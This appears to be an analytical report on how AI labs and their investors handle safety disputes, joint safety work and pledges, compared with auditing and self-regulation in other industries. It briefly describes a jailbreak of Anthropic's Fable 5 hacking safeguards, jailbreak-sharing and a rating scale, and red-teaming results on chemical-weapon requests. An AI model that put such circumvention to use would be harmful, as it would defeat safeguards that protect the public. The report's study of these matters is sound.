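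The government made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and the courts split. The California court suspended one designation and in August ruled it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could cause problems for any lab that wants to limit how a government uses its models. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

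### Amazon's warning about Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, not just Anthropic's.

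The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Then the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

Anthropic thought the order was a serious overreaction. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, agreed that the response seemed "way out of line" with them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

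After the government ran its own tests, federal AI testers and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. The models did not return until 1 July, after further fixes, which suggests the safeguards could be improved. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which gives this account, relies heavily on one unnamed US official, and outside specialists wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

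At least five companies besides Amazon called officials to raise concerns, according to Axios, which didn't name them, so it's unclear whether Google, Microsoft or Nvidia was among them. The National Security Agency had been pressing for export controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon told GeekWire that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations.

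As a shareholder, Amazon had a lot to lose. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. If the order had reduced that value by even 1 percent, a stake the size of the one Amazon held in November would have lost about $1.4 billion. The damage didn't last, since Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion after its November IPO, but Jassy couldn't have known that in June.

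One reading is that an investor reported a safety problem at its own expense, but Amazon had other possible reasons to report it. A hacking tool endangers its cloud customers, including the government, and Amazon has its own Nova models to sell. Jassy may also not have expected such a drastic order, in which case he did not knowingly accept the loss. Herrera and Nolan could not determine what he expected, but they thought he almost certainly knew how strained Anthropic's relations with the administration were.

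Amazon and Anthropic have published no agreement on what should happen when one of them finds a flaw and they disagree about how serious it is. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a problem before they disclose it, but officials heard about this flaw within two days of the release. An agreed waiting period, with an exception for emergencies, might have given Anthropic time to fix the flaw or show that it was trivial.

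### The September call for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September was a more direct test of whether investors would accept delay. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and slower growth would normally hurt existing shareholders.

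Nvidia was the most hostile of the investors. In August, Huang said labs should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. By mid-September he was putting the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Hong (2026) reported in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* that Huang called AI leaders irresponsible for frightening people and suggested they had "ulterior reasons". Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported that he wanted the United States to move as fast as it could, though he added that speed shouldn't mean unsafe products.

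Huang had suggested that warnings about AI-driven hacking double as a sales pitch, according to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026). He had a point about motives, since a lab that calls its model dangerously capable is also calling it capable. A slowdown might also help today's leaders stay ahead. But Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so Huang's motives deserve the same suspicion.

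Amazon took a middle position, telling Reuters that labs should release models only when they were safe and fully tested, but it did not back a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Moore (2026) reports in *Get the foundation right* that in November the head of AWS, Matt Garman, argued that safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI.

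Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's own lab, DeepMind, supported Amodei's call. It isn't clear whether he was speaking for Google or what Microsoft thought of the call.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought more Anthropic shares at the IPO despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may have thought a slowdown was unlikely, or that Anthropic would do well even if one happened.

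### How the cases fit the predictions

The incentive model predicted that investors would back caution when it protected their own customers and resist it when it would cause a long delay. The table compares each investor's main commercial interest with what the investor did.

| Episode | Investor | Commercial interest | What it did | Relation to the safety position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, 2023 | Microsoft | Keep OpenAI's team and products going | Offered jobs and helped Altman return | Clashed with the board's authority, but not over a specific danger |
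| Restructuring, 2025 | Microsoft | Shares, licence and cloud sales | Bargained for all three | No known position |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Microsoft | Keep Claude in its products | Supported Anthropic in court | Agreed |
| Fable, 2026 | Amazon | Mixed | Reported a flaw to the government | Favoured caution, against its interest as a shareholder |
| Slowdown, 2026 | Nvidia | Sell more chips | Opposed it | Clashed |

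Amazon's warning about Fable fits the first part of the prediction, since hacking threatens the businesses that rent Amazon's servers. But the model is incomplete because it only covers an investor putting pressure on the lab. Amazon went to a government that could force a withdrawal, and neither company controlled what happened next.

Nvidia's case shows the limits of relying on common ownership to slow the race between AI labs. Its stakes in the labs are worth tens of billions of dollars, but it sells hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, so it would probably oppose a general slowdown even if it owned much more of every lab.

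None of these episodes tests the prediction that Microsoft would become more patient with OpenAI after investing in Anthropic. Testing it would require OpenAI to delay an important model and outsiders to learn how Microsoft reacted.

Three disputes also can't show how often investors put profit ahead of safety. People know about these three because they became public fights, while an investor that quietly talked a lab into or out of a delay would leave little trace. The disputes also aren't independent, since the first helped cause the second. Even if they were a random sample and the investor had followed its commercial interest every time, they would be weak evidence, because an investor that did so only 37 percent of the time would still do so in all three disputes about one time in twenty.

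## What labs and investors have produced together, and whether they kept their pledges

Since 2023, safety staff at the labs and their investors have been warning each other about attacks and writing shared guidance on testing, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they made a set of safety commitments to the White House. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised a public library of tests for frontier models and secure ways to share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, as the Forum announced at the time. Nvidia is not a member. Apart from Meta, the members are OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors.

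In 2023, members of the Frontier Model Forum had to develop and deploy frontier models. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, they now have to be able to develop them "or deploy at scale", so a cloud company that mostly sells other companies' models could qualify. Members must also publish guidelines for assessing risks, support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The most demanding rule requires safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company could probably satisfy this rule with a written procedure that it had never used to delay a deployment.

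The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each company. Most work in policy or public affairs. The founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the annual report doesn't mention one. Any decision by the board to criticise a member company would fall to that company's own employee and five employees of its rivals, suppliers and shareholders.

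The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, very little for companies that sign cloud contracts worth $100 billion.

The AI Safety Fund, a separate fund of about $12 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, pays for outside research. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. One grant went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with laboratory photographs. Any lab can use it to check whether a model might help someone make a dangerous virus. Without a shared test, each company would have to pay virologists to write its own questions, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

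The fund has become less independent since it started. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed it until announcing in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum then took over. Researchers who want money to test the labs' models now apply to a body whose board members work for the labs and their investors. There is no public evidence that this has affected any grant.

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 short briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* list. A brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep to themselves. Another describes a growing consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. A report offers a common vocabulary for outside assessments.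 The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a safety framework covering advanced cyberattacks.

The incentive model predicted that investors would care most about harms to their own customers, such as hacking. But the Forum has published at least as much about biological risks, which threaten everyone. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because writing a brief takes an investor almost no money or effort, and the labs may have chosen the topics.

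### Warning each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping with weapons. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum planned to try similar exchanges with AI companies outside its membership.

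The Forum gave no figures and described no cases, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could report each year how many warnings members exchanged, and how many led to a fix, without revealing much.

The agreement is voluntary and doesn't replace reporting to the authorities. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells a regulator about something that has already gone wrong. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress that the Forum publishes information about risks on its website but keeps the exchange between companies private.

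Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 was the kind of finding the agreement covers. Amazon told Anthropic, but neither company seems to have said whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement don't mention any waiting period before a company takes a warning to the government.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Fable jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure it. In November 2026 the Forum published a first version of a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines four scores:

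- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
- **Capability scope:** how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
- **Ease of deployment:** how readily someone can put those abilities to use.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily someone could find the technique.

Suppose thousands of people have shared a jailbreak that gets a model to explain a famous software flaw that every security scanner already detects. A second jailbreak took specialists three months to develop, but it gets the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software. The first is likely to get more attention because anyone can try it. A common scale should help a security team see that the second may be more urgent, and explain why to a government. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the framework to CVSS, which security teams already use to rate the severity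 of ordinary software flaws.

The four scores closely match those in a draft by Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported on the draft in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* on 3 July, two days after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic explained that, under the draft, a jailbreak got the lowest rating if it gave attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however easy it was to use. The rule is sensible, but it also suited Anthropic, whose main defence of Fable 5 had been that other public models could find the same flaws.

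The Forum's version is more credible because Amazon, which had reported the Fable jailbreak, helped to write it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all endorsed it publicly. It is probably the clearest example of labs and investors turning a disagreement into a shared method.

The scale still needs testing. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. If Amazon's staff rated a jailbreak critical and Anthropic's rated it trivial, the scale would not help them agree on how serious it was. The two companies could test this by rating the Fable jailbreak separately and publishing their ratings. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

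The Forum presents the scale as a way to set priorities. Its announcement doesn't say that any rating requires a company to fix a flaw by a certain date, warn anyone or withdraw a model.

### Project Glasswing

The largest joint safety project so far began outside the Forum. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of putting it on general sale, Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so all four of the main technology investors took part. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

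Anthropic supplied the model and up to $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The partners agreed to search their own systems for flaws and, as far as they could, share what they learned. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published about six weeks into the project, reports that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't give separate totals for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, so it is unclear how much each investor contributed.

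Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs took much longer. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A known flaw is still dangerous until it is fixed, especially once other companies have similar models.

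Anthropic was cautious in holding back Mythos Preview, and outsiders such as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision. It is weaker evidence of caution by the investors, because nothing public suggests that any of them asked for the restriction or had to approve it. They gave up some cloud sales while the model stayed off the market, but they got early use of a powerful tool for protecting their own products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also sell the model to other participants through their clouds.

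The partners also had no known say in when the restriction ended. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) stated that a general release would need safeguards that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Fable 5 came out a week later, and Amazon's researchers soon got around its safeguards. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. A joint review with published minutes could have shown what changed in that week.

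### The White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments are the best-studied promises that labs and investors have made together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in July 2023, and Nvidia followed in September. The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Weights are the numerical settings that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

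*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 signatories on the eight commitments. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside experts to attack its model. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each company. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

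The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The table shows the scores Wang and colleagues gave the two labs and the four investors, both overall and on three of the commitments. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting model weights | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
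|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The labs averaged 82 percent and the investors 67 percent. All four investors scored lower than the labs on red-teaming, and Amazon and Microsoft scored lowest. The researchers found no public evidence that either had brought in outsiders to attack its main model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Google scored higher than either lab on research into AI's risks to society.

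The 16 companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, or 23 percent if Palantir gets full marks, as it does in some of the paper's figures. This commitment matters especially for partnerships because a lab's weights are often stored in its investor's data centres. Someone who broke into Amazon's systems might be able to steal Claude. But the researchers scored each company on its own main model, so Amazon's 33 percent is weak evidence of how well it protects Anthropic's weights.

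Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else, but most of the gap probably has causes other than membership. The Forum admits only companies that already have a record of safety work. Its members also signed the commitments in the first round, so they may have been more eager or had more time to fulfill them. And companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum.

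The overall scores may also be a little too high. Four of the 30 questions were about labelling AI-made sound and images, and many companies got full marks on these because they made no models that produce either. But the evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect the Forum's later information-sharing agreement.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Nvidia. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the next summit in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They also agreed to stop developing a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough, Tech Monitor reported. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise but said regulation would have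 to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the signatories when the deadline passed on whether they had published a policy containing everything the commitments required. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a copy of the group's press release, reports that ten of the 16 fell short and that the best grade was a B-. The grades depend on the group's reading of fairly loose wording, so the number of companies that published anything at all is more reliable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an independent organisation that tests AI models, included frameworks from both labs and from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

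AI labs are doing less well at keeping their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system appears to be eroding before governments have a lasting replacement for it.

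Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Overall scores have barely changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The two indicators the institute added could easily account for that difference.

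The institute openly wants to pressure companies, and several of the experts have long argued for stricter control of AI. Readers who worry less about extinction might give higher grades for the same evidence. But checking whether a company has weakened a written pledge mostly means comparing two documents, so that finding depends less on the experts' opinions.

The index, the most detailed recent scorecard, covers Google through DeepMind. It doesn't grade the other three main investors, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and contains almost no information about them.

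### What scorecards miss

These scorecards mostly grade what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues gave a company the same zero whether it had done nothing or had done good work without disclosing it. Nvidia, for example, may protect its model weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they kept their commitments.

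Companies can also get credit they don't deserve. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. More seriously, a scorecard based on company documents would probably have rewarded Microsoft for its published account of joint reviews with OpenAI, although Microsoft had skipped the review for its test in India.

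Two other projects avoid this problem by testing the models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, attacks each new model and publishes how often its safeguards fail. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A company can't improve these results by writing a better policy document. But the tests usually start after a model is released, and they can't show whether the lab skipped a review or an investor pressed for an earlier launch.

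Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done to meet it. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments next to the steps it has taken, but didn't accept the page as proof that Anthropic had kept those commitments. A lab and its investor could improve disclosure by publishing a similar page for the promises they make to each other.

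### Whether joint work can stop a release

Labs and investors have cooperated well on work that benefits all of them. A shared virology test saves each company money, a warning about a jailbreak protects several models, and every Glasswing partner wanted safer software. This fits the prediction that competitors would share methods and warnings long before they agreed on release dates.

Neither the Forum nor any other joint project is publicly known to have delayed a model that its developer wanted to release. This could have happened in private, but none of the Forum's three stated tasks (identifying good practice, supporting research and helping companies share information) gives it authority over a release. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview.

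The four companies that weakened their pause pledges are all members of the Forum. Weakening the pledges doesn't necessarily break the Forum's rules, since a company can drop a public pledge to pause and still have reviews that could delay a model. The companies can also reasonably argue that, as in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone falls behind and reduces the risk far less than all the labs could together. That argument supports replacing the separate pledges with a shared one. The Forum would be a natural place to negotiate it, if its members could settle the antitrust questions.

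## Evidence from other industries on paid auditors and self-regulation

If the Forum's members jointly pledged to pause, someone would have to check that they kept the pledge. The obvious candidates are an auditor that each lab hires and pays, or an industry body like the Forum. Other industries have used both arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of them worked.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

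Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

To prevent cheating, the rules barred auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

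Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 240 plants stayed under the old rules and 233 spent two years under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
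- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

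The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant complying. The new rules cut that by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Gujarat could therefore get more honest reports from its existing auditors by removing their financial incentive to be lenient.

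The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), although the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from accurate audits. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

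Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each change separately. They also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, re-checks may not help much, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If an auditor gets a higher fee but no re-checks, the auditor can keep the extra money without doing a better job.

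The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other three changes, which gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But other things may have changed at the same time. A lab that adopted only one of the four changes, such as a fixed fee, couldn't assume it would get Gujarat's results.

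Re-checking would be easier for AI in one respect, because a lab can save an exact copy of a model for someone else to test months later, while a factory's pollution varies from day to day. However, the Gujarat re-checkers had standard instruments, a legal limit to compare their readings with, and the backing of a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, which is trivial compared with what labs spend on computing.

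### Who pays for bond ratings

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

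For bonds issued between 1971 and 1974, when only Moody's charged borrowers, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged borrowers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because it would also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that gave it a stronger motive to do so, because they were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

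The effect was small. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. An auditor of AI labs might show a similar bias, correctly approving clear cases but giving a valuable client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline test result.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and reports that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting defaults, possibly because borrowers tell more to an agency they have hired. AI auditing involves a similar trade-off between independence and access, since a lab may let an auditor it hired see models and staff that it would keep from one it didn't. The Gujarat system avoided this trade-off because the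 law required plants to admit the auditor, whoever paid.

Rating agencies that charge investors aren't always neutral either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that these agencies lean towards ratings that suit their clients' holdings, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who can spot the bias. If Amazon paid for an audit of Anthropic, the auditor would be working for one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The auditor might be stricter in private, because Amazon would want to know about problems, and more lenient in anything it published.

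### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the whole chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

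The programme gave companies areas to work on but set no targets. One code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they had to be, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

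King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 American factories were required by law to report from 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each factory with others of its size and type.

Companies with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have made any company worse, but they found no sign that it had helped. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining.

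King and Lenox suggest that a self-regulatory group without penalties attracts companies that want to benefit from its reputation. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a poor performer gets the same credit as a good one, and some protection from criticism after an accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem among the standard obstacles to self-regulation, along with members who make little effort after joining.

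The study measured only toxic emissions, and members may have done better in other areas, such as preventing accidents. They may also have reported their emissions more honestly. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry later replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles Responsible Care in its early years in that its rules require members to have procedures, such as reviews that could delay a model, but don't set results that members must achieve. Unlike the chemical association's members, the Forum's members score better than other companies on published safety work. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study with AI companies. They could compare members with non-members only because the law required every large factory to report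 its emissions in the same form.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's own inspector, explains that the utilities realised an accident at one company would hurt them all.

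The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO sends about 20 inspectors to each nuclear site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, including two at the site.

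INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 means a shutdown, though as of 2011 INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's ratings and charges lower premiums to the best sites. It would probably consider ending the cover of a utility that left INPO.

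A technology investor could in principle put similar pressure on an AI lab, because the lab needs the investor's chips and an accident would cost the investor money. But unlike the nuclear insurer, which makes nothing from extra electricity sales, Amazon earns more when Anthropic grows faster, so it has a reason to oppose delays.

Peer pressure alone sometimes worked slowly. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO then helped force out the utility's leaders in 1988, which greatly improved INPO's reputation.

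INPO keeps its inspection reports private, arguing that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. This can leave the public less informed. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. But the GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's reports instead of doing its own inspections, and NRC inspectors at each plant had to read the reports.

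The evidence that INPO works is weaker than its reputation suggests. American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and the country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. But every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

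James Ellis, a former president of INPO, has attributed its success to five things: committed chief executives, a mission limited to nuclear safety, support from the industry, accountability and independence. In the slides that list them, Ellis includes insurance rates and confidentiality under accountability. The Frontier Model Forum is far behind INPO on most of these points.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
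|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget or revenue | $99 million (2010) | $3 million (2025) |
| Board | Mostly chief executives | One employee of each member, mostly from policy or public affairs |
| Inspections of members | Every site, every two years | None announced |
| Cost of a bad result | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, a possible report to the regulator | None announced |

INPO is now struggling to attract new reactor companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some thought it was too early to commit, and most had never built a reactor. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's own safety culture. That argument is risky if INPO's success depends on the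 backing of a strict regulator.

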